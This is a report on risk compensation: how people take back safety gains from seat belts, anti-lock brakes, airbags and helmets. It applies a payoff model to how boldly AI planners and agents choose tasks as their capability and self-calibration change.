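| The driver has a motive to change | No | Weak, since a crash still costs money and trouble | Yes, a faster or more enjoyable trip |
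| The driver is free to change | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the limits of traffic and law |

The steering column should therefore keep nearly all its benefit, while the brakes should lose part of theirs. The effect of seat belts is disputed. Evans estimated *f* for compulsory belts at between −0.1 and 0.2, and suggested that fastening a belt may remind drivers that they could crash. Other researchers think belt laws have led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

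Even together, the four conditions make an offset likely but do not determine its size. Elvik's list, which Vrolix also gives, adds that people are more likely to respond when the engineering effect is large. But a large cut in deaths per crash is harder to cancel, so an effective device may provoke a stronger response than a weak one and still keep more of its benefit.

### The matching case for planners

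The evidence from cars carries over only partly to AI planners. Drivers keep the gain from a safer steering column because they do not notice the change. A planner that predicts results with a model of the world responds to any improvement in that model, however small. A better model also affects the task, and a planner with a broad goal can choose bolder plans. Such a planner therefore meets three of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, so the argument that it will keep the safety gain has to rest on the remaining one, motive.

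An optimiser picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and this rule does not hold its failure rate at a fixed level. Suppose a planner can choose a ten-step plan worth 100 points or a hundred-step plan worth 105. When each step has a 1% chance of ruining the plan, the short plan is worth about 90 points on average and the long one about 38. When the chance falls to 0.1%, they are worth about 99 and 95. The planner chooses the short plan both times, so its failure rate drops from about 10% to 1%. It keeps the whole safety gain, even though it loses only the plan's points when it fails. If failure also caused damage or prevented it from trying again, the long plan would be worth even less.

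A designer could accidentally build in something like Wilde's target by telling the planner to choose the most valuable plan with a predicted failure rate of at most 10%. If bolder plans are always worth more, the planner will respond to each improvement in its ability by becoming bolder until the predicted rate is 10% again. A planner that subtracts a penalty for each failure has no such level to return to, although it may still become bolder when the extra value is large enough.

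To keep the gain, a planner must also estimate its own error rate accurately. Suppose the long plan is worth 150 points and each step still has a 1% chance of ruining the plan, but the planner believes the chance is 0.1%. It will expect about 136 points from the long plan and 99 from the short one, choose the long plan, and fail about 63% of the time. With an accurate estimate, it would expect about 55 points from the long plan and 90 from the short one, and choose the short one. Fatal crashes are so rare that a motorist can hardly correct a similar mistake about them from experience, but a planner that attempts thousands of tasks can compare its predicted successes with its actual ones, provided someone records the failures and feeds them back to it.

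## The view that it depends on the stakes: a model of how bold to be

The planner that chose between a ten-step plan worth 100 points and a hundred-step plan worth 105 kept its whole safety gain. If the long plan were worth 150 points, the planner would still choose the short one when each step has a 1% chance of ruining the plan, but it would switch to the long one when that chance falls to 0.1%. It would fail about 10% of the time both before and after the improvement. For the same improvement in skill, the larger payoff raises the offset from zero to about 100%.

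On the third view, offsets generally arise this way. Their size depends on how much an actor gains by acting more boldly and how bad failure would be, so the same actor can keep a gain in safety in one setting and lose all of it in another. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), by Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, extends Peltzman's framework to airbags and shows that it allows any result, from drivers who take the whole benefit as safety to drivers who speed up so much that they end up less safe than before. A more specific prediction requires assumptions about how quickly the chance of success falls as action gets bolder, and about how good success and how bad failure would be.

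### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell made such assumptions in a 2024 model of an AI laboratory. The laboratory decides how capable a system to deploy (*C*). A more capable system benefits the laboratory more if all goes well, but is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Safety work (*S*) lowers that risk. Trammell asked whether more safety work still makes a catastrophe less likely once the laboratory adjusts *C* in response.

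In this report, *S* stands for a planner's capability and *C* for the boldness of its plan, an application Trammell does not make. The mathematics carries over because, as he points out, the formula isn't specific to catastrophes. It requires only an actor that chooses how much to attempt and may fail.

The chance of success is exp(−*C*/*S*), which means about 2.718 raised to the power −*C*/*S*. An actor that attempts nothing (*C* = 0) cannot fail. Each further unit of boldness multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, about 0.78 when *S* = 4 and about 0.90 when *S* = 10.

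Success is worth *C* + *k* and failure is worth 0. Since doing nothing is worth *k*, this number is the fallback value, or how much better it is to do nothing than to try and fail. The actor therefore chooses *C* to maximise

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A slight increase in boldness raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of success by a proportion 1/*S*. Greater boldness is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain exceeds the proportional loss. The two are equal when *C* + *k* = *S*, so the best choice is

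*C* = *S* − *k*.

Calculus gives the same answer: the derivative of the expected value is exp(−*C*/*S*) × (1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*), which is zero at that point. If *S* is no larger than *k*, the actor does best to attempt nothing. Otherwise, putting *S* − *k* in place of *C* gives the chance of success at the best choice:

exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

When *k* = 0, doing nothing is no better than failing, as for a planner that scores zero both for declining a task and for failing at it. Such a planner's chance of success is exp(−1), about 37%, whatever its capability. If *S* doubles, the planner doubles its boldness and fails as often as before, so the offset is exactly 100%. Wilde predicted this outcome for drivers because he thought they had a target level of risk, whereas this planner only maximises its expected payoff.

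For the planner with ten-step and hundred-step plans, *S* is about 100 steps if each step has a 1% chance of ruining the plan. If the payoff grows in proportion to the number of steps, the best plan is then about 100 steps long. If the chance of ruin is 0.1% per step, the best plan is about 1,000 steps long. Both plans succeed about 37% of the time.

When the fallback value is positive, a more capable planner fails more often. With *k* = 1, a planner with *S* = 1 does nothing and never fails. At *S* = 2 it chooses *C* = 1 and succeeds 61% of the time, and at *S* = 4 it chooses *C* = 3 and succeeds 47% of the time. Had it stayed at *C* = 1 when its capability doubled from 2 to 4, its success rate would have risen from 61% to 78%. Its bolder choice therefore offsets about 178% of that potential gain. The planner is still better off by its own measure, because its expected payoff rises from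 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.9.

This happens because a weak planner has something to protect and little to gain. As its capability grows, so do its possible gains, while the fallback value stays at 1 and so matters less. The planner's success rate falls toward 37%, the rate for an actor with nothing to lose. Trammell gives the example that if aeroplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly in them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

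*k* can also be negative, for an actor that would rather try and fail than do nothing, such as a student taking an exam that deducts more for a blank than for a wrong answer. With *k* = −1, the success rate is 14% at *S* = 1, 22% at *S* = 2 and 29% at *S* = 4. Such an actor starts out reckless and becomes less so as its capability grows.

### The payoff ceiling

In the model so far, bolder action has always brought a larger benefit if it worked. Real activities often have a ceiling beyond which bolder action brings no further benefit. Flying an airliner as recklessly as possible, for example, would save the passengers only a few minutes. The table adds a ceiling of *C* = 3 to the case where *k* = 1.

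| Capability *S* | Boldness, no ceiling | Success rate | Boldness, ceiling at 3 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the ceiling, the success rate follows a U-shape as capability grows. It falls up to *S* = 4, because the planner responds to each gain in capability by choosing a bolder plan. At *S* = 4 the planner reaches the ceiling, where more boldness would only add risk, so it keeps the same plan and each further gain makes that plan more likely to work. Someone studying this planner would therefore report an offset far above 100% between *S* = 2 and *S* = 4, but none between *S* = 10 and *S* = 30.

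Trammell expected the distance from the ceiling to explain much of the difference between activities. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win the race, so the driver holds back for fear of crashing, and a safer car should lead to more speed. Airline pilots have almost nothing to gain from recklessness. He also thought safety concerns were not yet holding AI laboratories back much, and that risk compensation could become stronger if future systems offered very large benefits along with large risks.

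A sharp ceiling is artificial, as Trammell acknowledged, because benefits usually level off gradually. With a gradual ceiling, the success rate still follows a U-shape, but a shallower one. Suppose success is worth 2 − exp(−*C*), which equals the fallback value of 1 when *C* = 0 and levels off at 2. The best boldness is then the natural logarithm of (*S* + 1)/2. The success rate starts at 100% when *S* = 1, falls to 82% at *S* = 2 and 80% at *S* = 4, and recovers to 84% at *S* = 10 and 91% at *S* = 30. This planner gets slightly bolder with every improvement, but beyond the dip it keeps most of the gain.

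### Misjudged capability

A planner chooses how bold to be based on the capability it believes it has, but its chance of success depends on its actual capability. If there is no ceiling, a planner with *k* = 1 and *S* = 4 that believes *S* = 8 chooses *C* = 7. It expects to succeed 42% of the time but succeeds only 17%. Its average payoff is 1.4, compared with 1.9 if it had judged its capability correctly.

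The opposite mistake lowers the average payoff by less. If the same planner believed *S* = 2, it would choose *C* = 1, succeed 78% of the time and earn about 1.6 on average.

Overconfidence also changes the effect of an improvement in capability. If the overconfident planner's actual capability rose to 8 and its belief did not change, it would still choose *C* = 7, and its success rate would rise from 17% to 42%. Bolder choices would not offset any of the gain, because the planner had already been acting as if it had the extra capability. But if it always believed itself twice as capable as it was, it would become bolder with each improvement, and its success rate would gradually fall toward 14%.

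Language models resemble the overconfident planner. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task and to choose whether to attempt it when failure carried a penalty. Every model overestimated its chances. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, as Trammell's model assumes, but the overestimates led to poor decisions. Some models lowered their estimates after failures and chose much better, while others did not. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

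Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, though Anthropic's Claude models did improve. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports more favourable results for stronger models. It compares small and leading language models on computer terminal tasks, with each model estimating its chance of success before it starts. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On a harder benchmark, every gap was 2 to 3 points wider. The models predicted less success on the harder tasks, but their actual success fell further, so a planner that moves on to harder tasks may misjudge itself more just when mistakes become more likely.

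### A fixed threshold

A designer might set a limit on the chance of failure, like the 10% cap that worked as a target risk, instead of having the planner weigh payoffs. For example, the planner might attempt any plan that it rates at least 80% likely to succeed. In Trammell's formula, exp(−*C*/*S*) is at least 0.8 when *C* is no more than about 0.22 × *S*. A planner with *S* = 10 therefore attempts plans up to a difficulty of about 2.2, and one with *S* = 20 attempts plans up to about 4.5. Doubling capability doubles the difficulty of the hardest plan the planner will attempt, but the highest failure rate is still 20%.

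The average failure rate depends on which tasks the planner gets. If the tasks are spread evenly up to the difficulty limit, it fails about 10% of the time both before and after the improvement. If it keeps getting only the old tasks, its failure rate falls to about 5%. So the threshold offsets the gain only if someone gives it harder tasks.

A planner can derive its threshold for acting from the stakes. In Trammell's terms, a plan is worth attempting when its chance of success exceeds *k*/(*C* + *k*), where *k* is the fallback value and *C* is the value the plan would add. If the fallback value is 4 and the plan would add 1, the planner should require a chance above 80%. If the plan would add 4, any chance above 50% is enough. A fixed 80% rule is therefore too cautious about some valuable plans and too bold about plans that add very little.

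Data on AI agents show how such a threshold would move. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, with length counted as the time a skilled person needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but both doubled about every seven months. A deployer who had applied an 80% threshold throughout would have given agents tasks twice as long about every seven months, while the failure rate on the longest tasks stayed at 20%. The stricter rule would have delayed each length of task by a little over a year compared with a 50% threshold.

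### How far ahead a planner should look

Designers of planning algorithms faced a related trade-off well before today's language models. A planner that looks further ahead can pursue more distant rewards, but it relies more heavily on a model of the world that may be wrong. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved an upper limit on how much a planner loses, compared with the best possible behaviour, when it estimates its model from limited data. Part of the limit comes from ignoring distant rewards and shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The rest comes from errors in the model, and it grows with look-ahead and shrinks with more data. A more accurate model therefore makes longer look-ahead worthwhile.

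A planner that looks far ahead can be misled by errors in its model in more ways. A world with ten situations and two possible actions in each allows 1,024 policies. A planner that considers only the immediate reward will always choose the same policy, however wrong its model of what happens next. With a long enough look-ahead, at least 256 policies could come out as best, depending on what the model predicts, so a small error can lead the planner to choose a bad one.

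Jiang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of this size. In almost all of them, the best look-ahead lengthened as the planner got more data. In a separate test, a search algorithm that planned by sampling possible futures did best at an intermediate depth, which increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. For the planner in *HaM-World*, the best look-ahead was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. That test kept the model fixed, so it supports an intermediate optimum but not the claim that better models move it.

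A planner may look further ahead to avoid trouble, so longer look-ahead isn't necessarily boldness. Still, in the 2015 experiments, more data both led the best planners to look further ahead and reduced their total losses. Rewards in these problems had a fixed maximum, which works like a payoff ceiling, so under the third view, we would also expect the planners to keep part of the gain as lower losses.

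### The shape of the success curve

With *k* = 0, Trammell's result holds for success curves other than exp(−*C*/*S*), as long as greater capability rescales difficulty, so that a planner twice as capable has the same chance at plans twice as hard. If such a curve has a best level of boldness, the success rate at that level stays the same as capability grows. The shape of the curve determines that rate.

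In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that the exponential form fits METR's data reasonably well. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its 50% horizon acts like a half-life. This predicts that the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

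Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the chance of failing change as a task goes on. A shape parameter below 1 means that the chance falls, and Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this as evidence against his own hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he notes that the shape parameter stays near 0.6 as models improve, and that better models mainly stretch the curve. Trammell's result needs this kind of rescaling. If payoff is proportional to task length and *k* = 0, the best success rate under a Weibull curve is exp(−1/shape), which is 19% for a shape of 0.6, compared with 37% for a shape of 1.

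METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which changes the conclusion much more. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, so the data do not settle which is right. But when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as METR reported, the log-logistic curve falls so slowly that expected payoff keeps growing with task length. On a typical curve of this kind, an agent succeeds about 14% of the time on tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. If payoff is proportional to length, the expected payoff of these tasks is nearly three times that of tasks at the horizon. At a hundred times the horizon, the agent succeeds only about 2% of the time, but the expected payoff is higher still. A planner that maximizes expected payoff would therefore always choose tasks at the payoff ceiling and would usually fail.

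The same problem affects one of Trammell's own alternatives, *S*/(*C* + *S*), to which he thought his results also applied. Once *S* exceeds *k*, the expected payoff under this curve rises with *C* without reaching a peak. The planner's best choice therefore depends on how often it would succeed at very long tasks, where the data are thinnest. Estimates can shift even in the middle of the curve. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

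These curves also compare different tasks, while a planner needs to know how its chances change as it extends one particular plan. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when some tasks are harder than others, the chance of failing can appear to fall over time even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish a real fall from this effect. Using this method on METR's data, Zhao found no clear fall within tasks for any model, and signs of a rise for five. Those five results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in a later version of METR's data they also depend on how the human times were obtained.

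*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested models on several families of tasks at different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric decline in success, the step-by-step equivalent of Trammell's formula. In the other eight, success followed a cliff, where strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. A planner facing a cliff would stop just short of it. If greater capability moved the cliff further away, the planner could become much bolder and still almost always succeed.

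Some improvements do not stretch the curve. Suppose a routine plan worth 10 points succeeds 80% of the time and a bold plan worth 20 points succeeds 45% of the time. The bold plan is worth 9 points on average and the routine plan 8, so the planner chooses the bold plan and fails 55% of the time. If a checking tool then raises the routine plan's success rate to 95% and does nothing for the bold one, the routine plan is worth 9.5 points on average. The planner switches to it, and the planner's failure rate falls to 5%. Trammell therefore recommends safety work that helps modest systems more than ambitious ones.

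### Attitudes to risk and repeated choices

Winston and colleagues assume, to keep their model simple, that drivers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. Trammell's model avoids part of the issue by measuring *C* in units of value to the actor. If boldness is instead measured in steps, doubling a plan's length may less than double the value a cautious planner places on its success. Suppose that value grows with the square root of the number of steps, and *k* = 0. The best plan is then half as long as a risk-neutral planner's, and it succeeds 61% of the time. The success rate still does not change with capability, so this form of caution lowers the failure rate without reducing the offset.

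The assumption of a single decision matters more. *HaM-World*'s planner makes a new plan after every step, so it can correct a bad step before it ruins the task. An agent that can try another task after failing loses only the attempt, so it is close to the case where *k* = 0.

Suppose a failure ends all further attempts, as with some irreversible plans, but the planner keeps what it has already earned. A failure then also loses the planner whatever it would have earned from later attempts. On its last attempt it accepts a 37% chance of success, as before. With two attempts left it chooses a plan with a 53% chance, and with ten left, one with an 84% chance. These rates are the same at every level of capability because a more capable planner expects to earn more from its later attempts, so the fallback value grows in proportion to *S*. Greater capability therefore no longer makes the planner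 fail more often.

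## How much drivers and cyclists took back: seat belts, anti-lock brakes and helmets

Trammell's model cannot predict how much of a particular device's benefit people take back, so researchers have to measure it. They have tried most often with seat belts, anti-lock brakes and helmets.

### Watching belted drivers

The simplest test of risk compensation is whether people drive differently once they wear a belt. When the Canadian province of Newfoundland began to enforce a belt law, belt use there rose from 16% to 77%. Nova Scotia had no such law, and belt use there hardly changed. In both provinces, before and after the law, researchers measured drivers' speed, their gap to the car in front, whether they stopped at amber lights, and how they turned left across oncoming traffic. These behaviours changed in much the same way in the two provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers went more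 slowly on expressways after the law, the opposite of what we would expect from risk compensation.

If a belt cuts the wearer's chance of dying in a crash by 45%, the rise in belt use would cut deaths by about 30%. Road-safety researchers often assume that deaths rise with the fourth power of average speed, so drivers would have had to go roughly 9% faster to cancel the whole gain, for example 98 km/h instead of 90. A roadside survey should detect a change of that size, so the result counts strongly against a complete offset through speed.

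The Newfoundland evidence is weaker against a small increase in risk-taking. Police enforcing the belt law were also more visible to speeding drivers, which could have slowed traffic and hidden a slight tendency to drive faster. The averages could also hide a minority of drivers who did take more risks. And 23% of drivers still wore no belt, probably including many of the most reckless, so the law could not have made those drivers feel safer and take more risks.

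A 1994 experiment found the opposite. It tested people who usually wore belts and people who usually did not, and both drove faster and less carefully when belted. Unlike a survey of passing traffic, an experiment can compare the same person with and without a belt. But people behave differently when they know a researcher is watching, and being told to put on or take off a belt draws more attention to it than everyday use does. The experiment is good evidence that a belt can affect driving, though Newfoundland is better evidence of what happens when a whole population starts wearing one.

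### Counting deaths after belt laws

Economists usually look for risk compensation in death records, checking, as Peltzman did, whether deaths rise among people outside cars. Early studies of this kind had conflicting results. After New Jersey passed its belt law, there were fewer deaths per accident but more accidents. Comparing one state before and after a law cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at the time.

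*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) had a much better basis for comparison, using records from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York passed the first belt law in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed at its own pace, so states without a law showed what would probably have happened anyway. Primary enforcement laws, which let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let the police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, raised it by about 11.

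A simple comparison of belt use with deaths would mislead, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Belt use and deaths can then rise together even if belts save lives. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav allowed for lasting differences between states, such as weather and roads, and then used only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced. The table gives the estimated change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by a tenth, say from 60% to 66%.

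| Method | Deaths of car occupants | Deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states, allowing for the year and local conditions | 1.1% more | 1.6% more |
| Also allow for lasting differences between states | 0.5% fewer | 1.2% fewer |
| Use only the changes in belt use that laws produced | 1.3% fewer | 0.4% fewer, not distinguishable from zero |

With the first method, belt use appears to increase deaths both inside and outside cars. Some earlier researchers had taken similar figures as proof of risk compensation. With the last method, belts save occupants and have no clear effect on anyone else. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of compensating behaviour. They also found no significant effect of belt use on the number of accidents in 17 states over six years.

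"No significant evidence" doesn't rule out a modest offset. The margin of error on the last figure runs from nearly 3% fewer deaths outside cars to about 2% more. At the upper end, raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would kill about 300 more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists a year. The matching estimate is that the same rise would save about 1,500 car occupants, so the extra deaths would offset at most about a fifth of the lives saved. The estimate for occupants already accounts for any extra crashes that belted drivers cause.

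One of Cohen and Einav's results did not fit the others. When they related the laws directly to deaths, leaving out belt use, deaths outside cars were about 8% higher under laws that began with primary enforcement. The increase disappeared when they measured deaths on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one. They thought something other than belts was responsible but could not say what.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data, during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws had a smaller effect that varied with the statistical method. With the longer record, the unexplained rise in deaths outside cars was no longer significant. But when the economists gave more weight to populous states, such deaths rose after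 a state upgraded to primary enforcement in three of four versions of the analysis. This suggests some risk compensation, though most of their other tests showed none.

Anderson and colleagues estimated that occupant deaths fell by about 4.5% in the year a primary law took effect and by about 8% after four or more years. This is their most useful result for Wilde's theory, because a law's benefit should fade if drivers overreact at first and then drift back to their old level of risk. The first-year estimate is imprecise, so the growth is uncertain, but there is no sign that drivers gradually took the benefit back.

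Houston and Richardson went further in a 2007 study of federal death records from 1985 to 2002. They found that fewer pedestrians and other people outside cars died where more people wore belts, and that motorcyclist deaths fell after belt laws. This seems to mean that belts make drivers more careful, as Evans had suggested they might. However, the second row of Cohen and Einav's table shows the same apparent benefit to people outside cars, and it shrinks to almost nothing in the third row. States that promote belts probably do other things for road safety too. If so, those states would have fewer deaths of every kind, and a researcher could also credit belts with too many of the lives saved inside cars.

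### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer, and on most surfaces the car stops sooner. Drivers can feel the difference, so anti-lock brakes meet Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation much better than seat belts do.

The best-known test took place in Munich, where part of a taxi company's fleet had anti-lock brakes and the rest had ordinary brakes but were otherwise identical. According to Wilde, who made the trial one of his main examples, the two groups also worked at the same times of day and in the same seasons and weather. Over three years the company's cabs had 747 accidents. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been due to chance.

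The researchers also hid sensors in some of the cabs and recorded more episodes of extremely hard braking in those with anti-lock brakes. Observers posing as passengers reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and merged less smoothly. The drivers did not know they were being studied, so the trial avoids the main weakness of the 1994 belt experiment.

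If about half the cabs had the new brakes and both halves drove equally far, there were enough accidents that chance would rarely hide a real difference of 20%, though it could easily hide one of 10%. So the brakes brought at most a modest safety gain. The company fitted the brakes, so careful drivers did not end up in the safer cars by buying them, although drivers may have had some say in which cab they took. The result may not apply to other motorists, because taxi drivers earn more by finishing trips sooner and so have a stronger motive than most to drive faster when they have better brakes.

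The following year, the same company made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with very bad records. Accidents fell sharply in both kinds of cab. This is some evidence about drivers' motives, because the penalties reduced accidents when better brakes had not, as both Wilde and Peltzman would expect.

Researchers in Canada, Denmark and Germany also found that drivers responded to anti-lock brakes, tending to go faster, follow more closely and brake later. However, these changes could have offset only part of the brakes' safety benefit, as happened with Evans's drivers at the crossroads.

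Crash records show that anti-lock brakes changed the kinds of crashes people have. A 2004 Australian study found that they cut the risk of a multi-vehicle crash by 18% but raised the risk of running off the road by 35%. Suppose a group of drivers without anti-lock brakes has 600 crashes with other vehicles and 300 in which a single car leaves the road. With anti-lock brakes, they would have 492 and 405. The total would fall only from 900 to 897, even though the brakes had prevented 108 crashes of one kind and caused 105 of another.

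A mechanical explanation fits this pattern more easily than risk compensation, though risk compensation could explain part of it. When ordinary brakes lock the wheels, the car slides straight ahead even if the driver steers. Anti-lock brakes let the driver keep steering, so a driver who swerves in panic may miss the car in front and leave the road. Drivers who trust their brakes may also enter a wet bend too fast, but faster driving should cause more crashes with other vehicles too, and these became less common.

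Drivers may also have misused anti-lock brakes. Many had learned to pump ordinary brakes on slippery roads, but anti-lock brakes need firm, steady pressure. They also make the pedal shudder, and a startled driver may let go. A driver who misuses the brakes loses safety without choosing to take more risk. Misuse should decline as drivers get to know the brakes, while reliance on them should grow. Taxi drivers, who brake all day, are unlikely to have stayed confused for three years, so misuse is a poor explanation of the Munich result. It may explain much more among ordinary motorists, who seldom brake hard enough to set the system off.

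For motorcycles, by contrast, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found in 2010 that those with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than the same models without them. A motorcycle can fall over when a wheel locks, so the brakes' direct effect is probably much larger than in a car. Riders who choose safer brakes may also be more cautious, which would exaggerate the benefit. Even so, this is a large net gain from a device that riders can feel working.

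### Airbags and the meaning of "no effect"

Winston and colleagues studied airbags and anti-lock brakes among 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Carmakers were introducing both devices gradually at the time, so buyers could choose whether to have them. Unlike police records, the sample included drivers who had no accidents. During the study, 271 drivers changed to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes.

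The economists found that married drivers were more likely than others to have both devices, and that drivers with some college education were more likely to have airbags. They took buyers to be the more safety-conscious drivers, and they allowed for differences between buyers and other people when they estimated the chance of an accident. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the economists concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

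The evidence is too weak to support such a firm conclusion. Only 16 accidents in the sample involved evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut the risk of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a cut of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. Winston and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out partial or complete offsetting, but they also could not rule out that there was no offsetting at all.

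The size of the offset also depends on which engineering forecast they used. They report that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration expected early airbags to cut injuries by 20% and deaths by up to 40%. Their estimate of a 20% cut in injuries matches the injury forecast, which implies no offset. But they compared it with the 40% forecast for deaths and concluded that half the benefit had disappeared and that "considerable" offsetting had occurred. They did not observe anyone's speed, so they inferred the faster trips from the missing benefit.

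Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, reasoned similarly from a comparison of 2,627 American counties in 1970 and 1980. He found that differences in mandatory safety equipment had no significant effect on the death rate, and read this as some support for offsetting, in which drivers take back the safety benefit. His data cover far more people than the Washington sample, but the result has other possible explanations. The equipment may have worked less well than engineers expected, or the measure of regulation may have been too crude to show a real gain.

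Insurance records are hard to interpret for the same reason. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found in 1995 that injury claims for car models rose after the models got airbags. Harless and Hoffer later asked whether the rise occurred because the data included rental cars, whose drivers may differ from owners.

### Bicycle and ski helmets

A cyclist's helmet could change how overtaking drivers behave, as well as how the cyclist does. The English psychologist Ian Walker recorded about 2,500 vehicles passing a single cyclist, who wore a helmet some of the time. Drivers typically left 1.2 to 1.3 metres of room, but they left 8.5 cm less on average when the cyclist wore the helmet. They may have judged a helmeted cyclist to be more experienced or better protected. In that case, the drivers' risk compensation made the cyclist less safe.

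The Australian statistician Jake Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that the difference did not matter for safety, because the passing distances were still more than a metre. Walker disagreed and published a further analysis. They partly disagreed about whether to judge safety by the average distance or by the number of very close passes. The average can fall by 8.5 cm because drivers who would have left two metres leave slightly less, which endangers nobody, or because more drivers pass within touching distance. Either way, the experiment used only one rider, who knew when he was wearing the helmet and might have held a slightly different line on the road.

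Experiments on cyclists have mostly measured speed. In one, adults who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while those who did not normally wear one rode at the same speed either way. If a helmet simply made people feel safe enough to speed up, the second group should have ridden faster with one too. The result suggests that regular wearers feel exposed without their helmets, so their slower riding is not evidence that a helmet law would make other cyclists go faster.

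A 2019 systematic review by Esmaeilikia and others covered 23 studies on whether helmets lead to riskier cycling. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two supported it, both from the same research group. In many of the studies, helmet wearers cycled more safely. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and careful people are more likely to buy helmets, which could hide a small increase in their risk-taking. Still, the review makes it unlikely that riskier cycling cancels out much of the protection helmets provide.

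Accident records have been harder to interpret. A 1988 reanalysis of American data found that cycling deaths increased as helmet use rose, and its author named risk compensation as one possible reason. A Spanish study of accidents between 1990 and 1999 found no strong evidence of risk compensation but could not rule it out. More people may wear helmets when cycling becomes more dangerous for other reasons, which would produce the same false association that Cohen and Einav found with seat belts.

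Some studies found that skiers with helmets went faster on average and took more risks overall. Others found no link between helmets and risky behaviour, and fewer and less severe head injuries among wearers. Self-selection may work in the opposite way from car safety here, since people who ski fast have more reason to buy a helmet. Wearers would then ski faster on average than other skiers even if no one sped up after putting a helmet on. More skiers now wear helmets, but the overall death rate has not fallen. This could be because helmets do little in a high-speed collision with a tree, rather than because skiers take more risks.

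### What crash records leave out

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026), Maheshri and Winston, two of the economists behind the Washington study, argue that most road-safety studies cannot answer the questions they were designed to answer. They mainly criticize the use of police accident reports, which record only crashes. If a safety device leads drivers to crash more often, or a careful driver avoids a crash, a study of these reports will miss it.

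In the earlier example, a device cut deaths per crash by 40%, but crashes rose by 20%, so total deaths fell by only 28%. A researcher with only the police reports would find 60 deaths per 1,000 crashes instead of 100, and would report a 40% saving whether or not crashes had become more common.

Crash tests have the same limitation, because the engineers choose the speed of the car. Maheshri and Winston write that relying on them for policy is "to mistake the physics of the collision for the economics ..." They also dismiss studies that put cameras in cars, because drivers may behave better when they know about the camera and the most reckless people are unlikely to volunteer. Simulators remove the danger that drivers are supposed to be responding to.

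Maheshri and Winston trust only studies that count deaths across a whole population, including the many drivers who never crash, and that use a change drivers did not choose. Their leading examples of such changes are the laws studied by Cohen and Einav and by Anderson and colleagues. To show how badly other methods fail, they compare crash tests and police reports, which imply that belts cut deaths by roughly 40% to 60%, with studies of state laws, which imply cuts of around 4% to 9%. They attribute the gap to methods that leave out changes in behaviour and cover only crashes.

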